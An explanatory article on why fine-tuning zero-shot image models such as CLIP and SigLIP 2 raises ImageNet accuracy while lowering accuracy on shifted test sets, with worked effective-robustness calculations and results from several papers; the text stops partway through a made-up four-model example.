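# How fine-tuning raises a pretrained model's in-distribution accuracy and lowers its robustness to distribution shift

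## What are zero-shot models, fine-tuning and distribution shift?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "lemon" or "golden retriever". Developers often build one in two stages. They pretrain a neural network on a large, general collection of images, then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of the one task they care about. Fine-tuning usually raises the network's in-distribution accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on examples that come from the same source as the fine-tuning data but were not used in training.

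Once the classifier is in use, its pictures may come from a different source than the training data. They may come from an older camera, have unusual backgrounds, or be drawings when the training data had only photographs. Such a difference is called a distribution shift. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) mentions health workers in Thailand who saw performance degrade when they took classifiers for diabetic eye disease from the laboratory into the field. Researchers measure the effect with a second test set that has the same kinds of labels, but whose inputs look different or were collected differently. Accuracy on that set is called shifted accuracy here and out-of-distribution accuracy in many papers. Fine-tuning a good pretrained model often raises in-distribution accuracy and lowers shifted accuracy.

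### CLIP and its zero-shot head

Much of the research on this loss of robustness uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a family of models that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from public internet sources, without labelling the images by hand. To cover many subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query.

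CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Each training batch contains N = 32,768 image-caption pairs. The program compares every image in the batch with every caption by the cosine similarity of their vectors (the inner product, once both vectors have length one). Of these N² combinations, N are real pairs and N² − N are mismatches. The training loss treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the N captions as options, and each caption as one with the N images as options. Lowering the loss makes the vectors of real pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar.

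The OpenAI team had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption. That network learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words occurred, regardless of order. Replacing word prediction with matching images with captions made the simpler version another four times as efficient.

A model trained in this way has no built-in list of classes, so the user supplies one. For class names c₁, …, c_k, the steps are:

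1. Put each name into a caption s_j, such as "A photo of a lemon."
2. Run each caption through the text encoder h to get a vector h(s_j).
3. Run the image x through the image encoder g to get a vector g(x).
4. Choose the class whose caption vector has the largest inner product with the image vector, ⟨g(x), h(s_j)⟩.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) writes the same procedure as a matrix product. The k caption vectors are the columns of a matrix W, and the class scores are f(x) = g(x)ᵀW, where g(x) is the image vector. This is an ordinary linear classifier, in which each class's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image vector. The text encoder produces the weights from the class names alone, whereas a developer normally has to fit them to labelled images.

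The wording of the captions affects accuracy. For example, ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the bird, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." added 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet over bare class names, and that averaging the vectors from 80 different templates added another 3.5. Their best model then classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. An earlier zero-shot model, from 2017, had reached 11.5%.

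CLIP used like this is a zero-shot model, meaning a pretrained model that does a task without training on that task's labelled examples. The subject matter may still be familiar to the model, since CLIP's 400 million captioned web images presumably include many lemons. Zero-shot CLIP did badly on subjects that are rare or poorly captioned on the web. Radford and colleagues list lymph-node tumours, satellite images, German traffic signs and counting objects. A user with labelled examples of such a task has good reason to fine-tune.

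### Feature extractor, head, and what each kind of training changes

It helps to split a classifier in two. The feature extractor is every layer up to the last, and it turns an input into a vector of features. The head is the final linear layer, which turns features into class scores. In CLIP the image encoder is the feature extractor and the matrix W is the head. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write a predictor with a single output as f(x) = vᵀg_B(x), where B stands for the parameters of the feature extractor and v for the head. Pretraining supplies a starting value B₀. What happens to B and v afterwards distinguishes the methods:

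| Method | Feature extractor (B) | Head (v, or W in CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot use | stays at B₀ | caption vectors |
| Linear probing | stays at B₀ | trained on the target task |
| Full fine-tuning | trained further, starting from B₀ | trained on the target task |

Linear probing can only reweight the features learned in pretraining. Full fine-tuning can also change those features, so it usually reaches higher in-distribution accuracy. Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes for judging CLIP because full fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset and can hide what pretraining failed to learn.

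Many developers begin full fine-tuning with a randomly initialized head, while Wortsman and colleagues begin with the zero-shot model's caption vectors as the head. They call full fine-tuning "end-to-end" and count training only a linear classifier as another kind of fine-tuning, so a "fine-tuned" CLIP in the literature may have an unchanged feature extractor.

### ImageNet and five shifted versions of it

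ImageNet is the usual target task in this research. It has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to household objects, and researchers report accuracy on its 50,000 held-out images. Five other test sets use its classes with different images.

| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes covered | What differs from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | a fresh collection by the same procedure |
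| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | black-and-white sketches |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 113 of its 313 | random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong |

ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the five. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same site, Flickr, in a similar period and gave the same instructions to the crowd workers who checked them. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. This drop was too large to be chance, because a test on 10,000 images measures a model's accuracy to within about one point either way. Years of tuning against the old test images did not seem to be the cause either. If they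 had been, later models should have gained less and less on the new images, but every point gained on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were slightly harder. How much of the drop is due to the models is open to dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that corrected for statistical biases in the selection and estimated a drop of only 3.6 points.

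The change of style is much larger in ImageNet-R (R for renditions). ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues collected the kinds of images those instructions excluded, using search terms like "origami", "tattoo" and "embroidery". A ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures from the same 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. ImageNet-Sketch removes colour as well. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) searched Google Images for "sketch of" each class name, restricted the results to black and white, and deleted irrelevant images by hand. AlexNet, a much older network, classified 12% of the sketches correctly.

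ObjectNet is a set of photographs that show objects in less typical positions and settings than ImageNet, where chairs, for example, tend to stand upright in rooms. For the 2019 paper *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had crowd workers photograph objects in their own homes, with randomly chosen instructions for how to turn each object, where to place it and what angle to shoot from. Performance was 40 to 45% lower than on other benchmarks. Some of ObjectNet's labels may be wrong, but a later check that allowed for this still found a substantial drop.

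ImageNet-A is a different kind of test set because its makers used classifiers to choose the pictures. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs of 200 classes and removed any that either of two ResNet-50 models classified correctly or assigned more than 15% confidence to the correct class. They then picked clear, valid images by hand from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the classifier filtering and 80 entered the test set. They estimate that people can recognise about 90% of the images in ImageNet-A. Because the pictures were selected using ResNet-50's errors, a low score means that a model shares ResNet-50's weaknesses, but not necessarily that it is bad at unusual photographs in general.

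### The baseline trend and effective robustness

A classifier that does well on ImageNet tends to do well on these other sets too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, showed how regular this relation is. They tested 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions, some with unmodified images like those above and some with images artificially degraded by effects such as noise or blur. For each shifted test set, they plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical. If a set covered only some of ImageNet's classes, they computed both accuracies on just those classes.

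All 78 standard models, those with ordinary training on ImageNet alone, lost accuracy on ImageNetV2. The loss was predictable, because when each model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 is plotted against its accuracy on ImageNet, the points fall almost exactly on one line. The r² of the fit, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that in-distribution accuracy accounts for, was 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch followed the same broad pattern, but ImageNet-A did not, because of how its makers chose the images. Models weaker than a ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, and above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet went with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The plot therefore bends sharply and needs a separate line on each side of the bend.

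The points lie on a straight line only after a change of scale. Taori and colleagues replaced each accuracy p by its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). The logit stretches the ends of the scale: the step from 50% to 51% is worth 0.04, while the step from 98% to 99%, which halves the number of errors, is worth 0.70. The baseline trend is a linear regression on this scale, fitted to the standard models only. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it out as

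β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where x is in-distribution accuracy, w and b are the fitted slope and intercept, and expit is the inverse of the logit, which turns the result back into an accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is its shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts for it:

ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_in(f)).

Taori and colleagues motivate the definition with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% in distribution and 75% on shifted data, while model B scores 90% and 76%. By shifted accuracy alone, B is slightly better, although it loses 14 points to the shift and A loses 5. As an illustration, if the fit gave w = 1 and b = −0.6, the trend would predict a shifted accuracy of about 69% for model A and about 83% for model B. Model A's effective robustness would then be about +6 points, and model B's about −7.

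Effective robustness and shifted accuracy can move in opposite directions. If training raises a model's shifted accuracy by one point when the trend predicted a gain of three, its effective robustness falls by two points even though its accuracy has improved on every test. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report the change in shifted accuracy after an intervention, which they call relative robustness. A claim that fine-tuning "reduces robustness" may refer to either quantity.

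Few of the 204 models had much effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, most techniques designed to make classifiers robust left them close to the line. Training on far more data sometimes raised effective robustness by one or two points, but sometimes didn't help. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images ended up 0.23 points below the line. The zero-shot CLIP models of 2021 had much more effective robustness. Radford and colleagues found that, averaged over seven shifted test sets, these models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift by up to 75%.

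Part of that advantage may come from using ImageNet accuracy as the reference. Zero-shot CLIP never trained on ImageNet, so its ImageNet accuracy is not really an in-distribution score, and when that score is low, β predicts a lower accuracy under shift for the model to exceed. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP-style models trained on 15 million captioned photographs from another collection, YFCC. On ImageNetV2, the YFCC models looked more robust with ImageNet as the reference, and the ImageNet models looked more robust with a YFCC test set as the reference. The apparent gains of the CLIP-style models shrank when the prediction used both references. This objection applies to comparisons between models with different training data, but not to a drop in one model's shifted accuracy after fine-tuning, because that drop is measured without a baseline.

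Fine-tuning can raise a model's ImageNet accuracy while lowering its accuracy on shifted test sets, such as sketches and odd photographs. After training on labelled images of lemons, for example, a model can be worse at recognising a drawn lemon than it was before. This is puzzling because, across many models, higher in-distribution accuracy goes with higher shifted accuracy, so closely on some test sets that one nearly determines the other. A developer who sees a model's ImageNet accuracy climb would therefore expect its accuracy on the shifted sets to climb too, if perhaps by less.

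## How much accuracy on shifted data does fine-tuning cost?

In an early measurement from 2021, the OpenAI team that built CLIP froze the feature extractor of its best model, ViT-L/14@336px, and trained a new head on ImageNet's labelled images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, from 76.2% to 85.4%. The team estimated that the best published ImageNet results had taken about three years to improve by that much. Average accuracy over seven shifted test sets fell slightly.

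The average combines one large gain with several losses. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on the sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on the renditions of ImageNet-R. It barely changed on two sets of video frames. The team suggested that the gains from training on ImageNet are concentrated around ImageNet's own distribution. They could not confidently explain this, and did not know whether full fine-tuning would have the same effect.

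In this experiment, training changed only the head, so the model computed the same features for a sketch before and after training. The lost accuracy came from how the new head weighted those features. Damage to the feature extractor therefore can't fully explain lost robustness, although it may add to the loss when developers train the entire network.

### Full fine-tuning of the same model

Wortsman and colleagues trained the entire network, starting from the zero-shot head, for 10 epochs (passes through the training images) with little data augmentation beyond random crops. They also repeated the linear probing, so the zero-shot, linear-probed and fully fine-tuned versions of one model can be compared. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

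| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Change, zero-shot to full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | +9.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | +6.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | −9.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | −3.0 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | −5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | −12.3 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 | −4.8 |

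Full fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on the shifted datasets by 4.8 points. It was only 1.0 point more accurate than linear probing on ImageNet, but 4.0 points less accurate on the shifted datasets.

The changes look larger as error rates. Fine-tuning lowered the error rate on ImageNet from 23.4% to 13.8% but nearly doubled it on ImageNet-R, from 11.0% to 20.2%. Random variation in which images were chosen for the test sets cannot explain losses of this size. Even on ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 images, sampling error is only about one point either way.

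ImageNetV2 is the only shifted set on which accuracy rose. Its makers repeated ImageNet's collection procedure, so much of what a model learns from ImageNet's training images applies there too. This probably includes habits peculiar to ImageNet, such as which of two overlapping labels the annotators tended to choose, which are of little use for recognising an origami bird. Average accuracy on the other four sets fell by 7.6 points, so including ImageNetV2 in the average understates the typical loss.

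Accuracy fell most on ImageNet-A, perhaps partly because that set consists of photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. If training on ImageNet makes CLIP's mistakes more like those of other ImageNet models, its accuracy should fall most on a test set built from such mistakes. This can explain only part of the loss, because linear probing used the same labelled images and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A by just 1.6 points.

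The ObjectNet figures probably understate how much accuracy a user loses by fine-tuning the zero-shot model. Wortsman and colleagues built the zero-shot head from ImageNet's class names, but ObjectNet has its own names for the same objects, and captions with those names improve zero-shot accuracy by 2.3 points. A user of the zero-shot model can change the names by writing new captions, whereas the fine-tuned head is tied to the classes it was trained on.

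### Absolute and relative losses

There are two ways for fine-tuning to reduce robustness. In an absolute loss, shifted accuracy falls, as it did on four of the five sets above. In a relative loss, shifted accuracy may rise, but by less than the baseline trend predicts from the rise in in-distribution accuracy. (The word "relative" is a trap here, because the "relative robustness" of Taori and colleagues is the plain change in shifted accuracy, which measures the absolute loss.)

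One equation connects the two. A model's shifted accuracy is the accuracy that the trend predicts for it plus its effective robustness, by the definition of effective robustness. Subtracting the values before fine-tuning from those after it gives

change in shifted accuracy = [β(a₁) − β(a₀)] + [ρ₁ − ρ₀],

where a₀ and a₁ are the in-distribution accuracies before and after, β is the baseline trend, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the effective robustness before and after. The first bracket is movement along the trend. It is positive whenever in-distribution accuracy rises, because the trend slopes upwards. The second bracket is the change in effective robustness.

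ImageNetV2 makes a good worked example, because a fitted trend is available. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted one to the results of many ImageNet models and published the numbers:

logit(ImageNetV2 accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896.

For the zero-shot model:

1. Its ImageNet accuracy is 76.6%, and logit(0.766) = ln(0.766 / 0.234) = 1.186.
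2. The fit gives 0.9225 × 1.186 − 0.4896 = 0.604.
3. Turning 0.604 back into an accuracy gives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.604)) = 64.7%.
4. The model's measured accuracy on ImageNetV2 is 70.5%, so its effective robustness is about +5.8 points.

The same steps for the other two versions of the model give the rest of this table.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNetV2, predicted | ImageNetV2, measured | Effective robustness |
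|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 64.7 | 70.5 | +5.8 |
| Linear probing | 85.2 | 75.5 | 75.8 | +0.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 76.9 | 76.8 | about 0 |

Full fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 6.3 points. Movement along the trend added 12.2 points, and a drop in effective robustness took away 5.9. That drop erased the model's whole advantage over ordinary ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. Linear probing removed nearly all of the advantage too.

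An effective robustness of 5.8 points is large for this test set, since most of the models that Taori and colleagues tested with ImageNet accuracies near 76% were within a point of the trend. The prediction for the fine-tuned model is a little less certain than the one for the zero-shot model. Andreassen and colleagues fitted the curve to Recht and colleagues' results for models with ImageNet accuracies from 21% to 83%, so a prediction at 86.2% extends it slightly beyond its data. The +5.8 is also debatable because ImageNet accuracy is arguably not a true in-distribution score for a model that never trained on ImageNet.

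As long as the trend slopes upwards, any absolute loss of accuracy on shifted data means an even larger loss relative to the trend. On ImageNet-R, for example, accuracy fell by 9.2 points when the trend predicted a rise, so effective robustness must have fallen by more than 9.2 points.

The OpenAI team also trained heads on small numbers of labelled images per class. With 16 images per class, the new head matched the zero-shot head on ImageNet but was less accurate on the shifted sets. There was no movement along the trend, so the whole difference was a loss of effective robustness, the second bracket of the equation. With more training images, ImageNet accuracy rose and the remaining robustness advantage over ordinary ImageNet models shrank further.

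Which loss matters depends on the images the model will be used on. If they resemble ImageNetV2, the developer should fine-tune, because fine-tuning raises accuracy on such images by 6.3 percentage points. The relative loss only means that this gain is smaller than the trend would suggest. If users will upload drawings, fine-tuning causes an absolute loss, and the zero-shot model may be the better choice.

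### Why ImageNet accuracy cannot identify the robust run

How much fine-tuning lowers accuracy on shifted data also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and lowered accuracy under shift by 8.

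At the upper end of that range, ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on shifted data still varied widely. Runs of 10 epochs with learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under shift. Wortsman and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated the experiment with stronger data augmentation, including flipped and recoloured images.

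This undermines the usual way of choosing a model, in which a developer trains several versions, measures each one on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, and keeps the most accurate. When two versions are 0.3 points apart, the choice is nearly random, because 0.3 points is about the sampling error of a single accuracy measured on 50,000 images. At this level of accuracy, the baseline trend predicts that a 0.3-point difference on ImageNet will become a difference of about 0.4 points on ImageNetV2, far less than the 8 points that can separate two runs.

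Even a clear difference in held-out accuracy can lead a developer to choose the model that does worse under shift. Fine-tuning with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁷ raises ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowers accuracy under shift by 8. A developer who selects by ImageNet accuracy will choose the larger rate and won't see the loss.

A developer with labelled examples of the shifted data could solve the problem, and a test set of about a thousand images is enough to reliably detect an 8-point gap. But this works only for shifts that the developer has foreseen. Wortsman and colleagues instead average the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which makes the result much less sensitive to the learning rate.

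Two later papers allow an even closer comparison. In *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 that had almost the same zero-shot accuracies as Wortsman and colleagues' model. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) lists another such run, taken from earlier work. Both papers use plain fine-tuning as a baseline for their own methods. All three fine-tuned models scored 81.3% on ImageNet.

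| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned, Wortsman and colleagues | Fine-tuned, Suzuki and colleagues | Fine-tuned, listed by Morelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 71.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.7 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 71.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 46.3 | 46.1 | 49.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.0 | 36.7 | 37.8 | 44.5 |
| Average of these four shifted sets | 59.5 | 54.9 | 55.3 | 59.1 |

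The first two fine-tuned models lost more than 4 points on average, while the third lost 0.4 and improved slightly on sketches. The three models are indistinguishable on ImageNet and almost indistinguishable on ImageNetV2, but they are nearly 8 points apart on ImageNet-A. A single figure for how much accuracy CLIP loses on shifted data after fine-tuning therefore reflects the training recipe as much as it reflects CLIP. Still, all three models lost at least 5 points on ImageNet-A and at least 6 on ImageNet-R.

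Suzuki and colleagues also measured accuracy on ObjectNet, where it fell from 55.4% to 53.3%. Average accuracy over all five shifted sets fell from 58.7% to 54.9%, close to the fall from 58.1% to 53.8% that Wortsman and colleagues had reported for this size of model four years earlier. Suzuki and colleagues averaged three training runs with different random seeds, so one unlucky run probably doesn't explain the drop.

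### The same measurement on a newer model

Better zero-shot models than CLIP have appeared since, including SigLIP 2, a family of image-text models that Google released in 2025. Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned its ViT-B/16 version on ImageNet.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.5 | 82.8 | +4.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.3 | 72.3 | +1.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 91.7 | 75.1 | −16.6 |
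| ImageNet-Sketch | 68.9 | 57.2 | −11.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 55.2 | 37.4 | −17.8 |
| Average of these four shifted sets | 71.8 | 60.5 | −11.3 |

SigLIP 2 shows the same pattern as CLIP, but it gained less than half as much on ImageNet as the large CLIP model did and lost far more on the shifted sets. On ImageNetV2, the fit of Andreassen and colleagues predicts an accuracy of 66.9% before fine-tuning and 72.3% after it. Effective robustness fell from about +4.4 points to zero, so this model also ended up on the trend.

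Some of the 11.3-point loss may come from the training settings, so it doesn't show that newer models are more fragile in general. Morelli and colleagues used batches of 32 images, whereas Wortsman and colleagues used 512 for a CLIP model of this size. Over 10 epochs, the smaller batches mean 16 times as many updates, though each at a third of the learning rate. These settings also seem to have been poor for ImageNet itself, since the two remedies that Morelli and colleagues tried on SigLIP 2 reached 84.8% and 85.3% there. The result does show that a stronger starting model, with 91.7% accuracy on renditions, can still lose robustness when it is fine-tuned.

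The loss is not universal either. Its size depends on the data used in pretraining, and for some pretrained models average shifted accuracy rises.

### Tasks on which the zero-shot model does badly

In all the cases so far, the zero-shot model already did the task well. Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on two tasks from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks with distribution shifts from real applications. In FMoW, the model classifies the type of building or land use in a satellite image. The shifted test images come from a later period, and the score is accuracy in the world region where the model does worst. In iWildCam, the model identifies the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera, and the shifted test images come from cameras in other places. The score is macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false identifications for each species, then averages over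 species so that rare animals count as much as common ones.

| Task and test set | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW, in distribution (accuracy) | 28.0 | 73.3 |
| FMoW, shifted (worst-region accuracy) | 23.8 | 46.0 |
| iWildCam, in distribution (macro F1) | 15.1 | 52.1 |
| iWildCam, shifted (macro F1) | 15.5 | 39.9 |

Here fine-tuning improved all four measures. The zero-shot model scored below 30% on each, so it had little accuracy under shift to lose, and what it learned from the labelled images also helped in new places. The smaller ViT-B/16 model improved too. Morelli and colleagues report that worst-region accuracy on FMoW rose from 18.7% to 40.2%, and shifted macro F1 on iWildCam rose from 11.0 to 35.6.

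Fine-tuning can also raise accuracy on shifted data when the starting score is high, if the shift is mild. Wortsman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset of small images, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for it, from 92.5% to 95.9%. This resembles the result on ImageNetV2.

The gap between in-distribution and shifted accuracy is a bad measure of how much fine-tuning harms accuracy on shifted data, because the gap can grow even when shifted accuracy improves. On FMoW, the satellite task, fine-tuning almost doubled accuracy in the worst region, but the gap grew from 4 points to 27.

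## Why does a single training run depart from the trend that many models follow?

The baseline trend describes finished networks trained only on ImageNet. If one such network scores five points higher on ImageNet than another, the trend predicts how much higher it will score on ImageNetV2. A single network need not follow the same trend during training, especially if it learned from other data first.

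Fine-tuning changes a network's training data midway. CLIP trained on captioned web images before it trained on ImageNet's labelled images, so it can start fine-tuning well above the trend line that researchers fitted to ImageNet-trained networks. As it trains longer on ImageNet, its training becomes more like theirs, so it should move closer to the line. Checking this requires measurements during fine-tuning as well as before and after.

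### Pretrained models measured after every epoch

Andreassen and colleagues at Google made such measurements in 2021. Most of their networks were Big Transfer (BiT) models, a family of image classifiers of several sizes. These were pretrained on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, or JFT, an internal Google collection of 300 million images. The team also fine-tuned six common ImageNet-pretrained networks, from the old AlexNet to Wide-ResNet-50-2, on the small images of CIFAR-10. After every epoch they measured accuracy on in-distribution and shifted test sets. The shifted test set was CIFAR-10.1 for CIFAR-10, and ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R or ObjectNet for ImageNet.

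In all the pretrained networks, effective robustness started near zero, because a network with a new, random head gets almost everything wrong on both test sets. It peaked in the middle of fine-tuning and then declined. At the peak, the best BiT models had about as much effective robustness as zero-shot CLIP.

The advantage on ImageNetV2 had vanished by the end of fine-tuning. The model kept some of its advantage on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, where its accuracy levelled off at around 60%. Andreassen and colleagues did not know why the results differed between test sets. A network may learn little about origami or overturned chairs from ImageNet's photographs, so one pretrained on images of such things would keep part of its lead.

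Networks trained from random weights on the full dataset showed no significant effective robustness at any epoch. This rules out the simpler explanation that any partly trained network lies above a line fitted to fully trained ones. The departure from the trend requires pretraining on other data.

The curve hardly depended on the learning rate or the loss function. For the six networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, it also looked similar whether the team trained the whole network or only the head. The team trained only the head of the pretrained BiT models, so the ImageNet results cover only linear probing.

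Part of the rise and fall comes from the definition of effective robustness. Imagine an ideal model that loses nothing to the shift, so that its accuracy on ImageNetV2 always equals its accuracy on ImageNet. The fit that Andreassen and colleagues published gives these values for it, in percent and percentage points:

| ImageNet accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy that the trend predicts | Effective robustness of the ideal model |
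|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | +2.5 |
| 50 | 38.0 | +12.0 |
| 65 | 52.0 | +13.0 |
| 80 | 68.8 | +11.2 |
| 90 | 82.3 | +7.7 |

Even the ideal model's effective robustness would rise, peak and decline as its accuracy grew. Andreassen and colleagues therefore also divided each real model's effective robustness by that of the ideal model at the same accuracy. This ratio had no peak and mostly fell throughout fine-tuning. So the early rise comes largely from how effective robustness is defined, but the later loss does not.

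### What makes the advantage larger

Pretraining on more varied data raised the peak in effective robustness. When the team fine-tuned BiT models on CIFAR-10, those pretrained on JFT generally reached the highest effective robustness and those pretrained on ImageNet the lowest. The smallest architecture was an exception, and the team could not determine why. Pretraining on larger random samples of JFT also helped, up to 32 million images. The gains then stopped, perhaps because every model had the same number of pretraining steps and could not make use of more images.

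This seems to conflict with Taori and colleagues' earlier finding that training on more or fewer randomly chosen ImageNet images changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. However, more ImageNet images move a model along the ImageNet trend, while more JFT images add data from a source that the models on the trend were not trained on.

In one comparison, the harm from fine-tuning carried over to a later task. Two groups of BiT models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and one group was then trained further on ordinary ImageNet. When both groups were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the models with the extra ImageNet training peaked about one percentage point lower.

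Larger networks and networks fine-tuned on difficult examples also tended to reach a higher peak in effective robustness. The team compared training on the 5,000 easiest images in CIFAR-10's training set, the 5,000 hardest and 5,000 chosen at random, using a published score of how difficult each image is for neural networks. The hardest images produced the highest effective robustness, even in a network with random initial weights, but lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the random images. They may have improved robustness because CIFAR-10.1 contains more difficult images than CIFAR-10 and so resembles them more closely.

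### Rising accuracy in these runs, falling accuracy in CLIP

In the runs of Andreassen and colleagues, accuracy on shifted data kept rising while effective robustness fell. But fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on four of the five shifted versions of ImageNet, and Suzuki and colleagues found the same four drops in 2025. The most likely reason for the difference is where training started. A new head for ImageNet's 1,000 classes begins at about 0.1% accuracy, whereas Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's caption vectors, which already classified 76.6% of the test images correctly.

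The change in a model's accuracy under distribution shift is its movement along the trend plus its change in effective robustness. Suppose a network with a new head has its greatest effective robustness at 60% ImageNet accuracy and finishes at 80%. Movement along the trend adds about 22 points on ImageNetV2. Even if the network had the ideal model's 13 points of effective robustness and lost them all, its ImageNetV2 accuracy would still rise by about 9 points. Zero-shot CLIP gains less from movement along the trend, since full fine-tuning raised its ImageNet accuracy only from 76.6% to 86.2%, and it has a lot of effective robustness to lose on drawings and renditions.

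The OpenAI team's linear probe of CLIP fits this explanation. Its new head had to learn every class from the labelled images, so its accuracy on renditions must have risen from almost nothing during training, yet it ended 4.7 points below the zero-shot model's. The same training run therefore counts as a large gain when measured from the untrained head, but as a loss when measured from the zero-shot model.

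This is an inference from separate studies that used different pretrained networks. A direct test would fine-tune the same network twice, once from a new head and once from a working zero-shot head, and record both accuracies at every epoch. The starting point may also be only part of the explanation. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, cites a 2024 paper by Lin and Heckel in which accuracy under distribution shift fell late in training while in-distribution accuracy was still rising slowly.

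### Why finished models fall on one line

To understand why pretrained models depart from the trend, it helps to know why other models follow it. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the trend by the similarity of the models. Their measure of similarity is the dominance probability. For a model f_i and a model f_j that is at least as accurate, it is

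P(f_i(x) = y and f_j(x) ≠ y),

the probability that the weaker model classifies an image x correctly (y is the true label) while the stronger model gets it wrong. The name is confusing, because a value of zero means that the stronger model dominates the weaker one completely. It gets right everything that the weaker model gets right, and more.

In a made-up example with four models, the same images are easy for models A, B and C, and each of the three solves every image that the weaker ones solve. Model D does not follow this pattern.

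| Group of images | Share of original test set | Share of shifted test set | Standard models that solve the group | Part of the group that D solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 45% | A, B, C | 90% |
| Medium | 10% | 9% | B, C | 30% |
| Hard | 10% | 9% | C only | 30% |
| Hardest | 20% | 37% | none | 50% |

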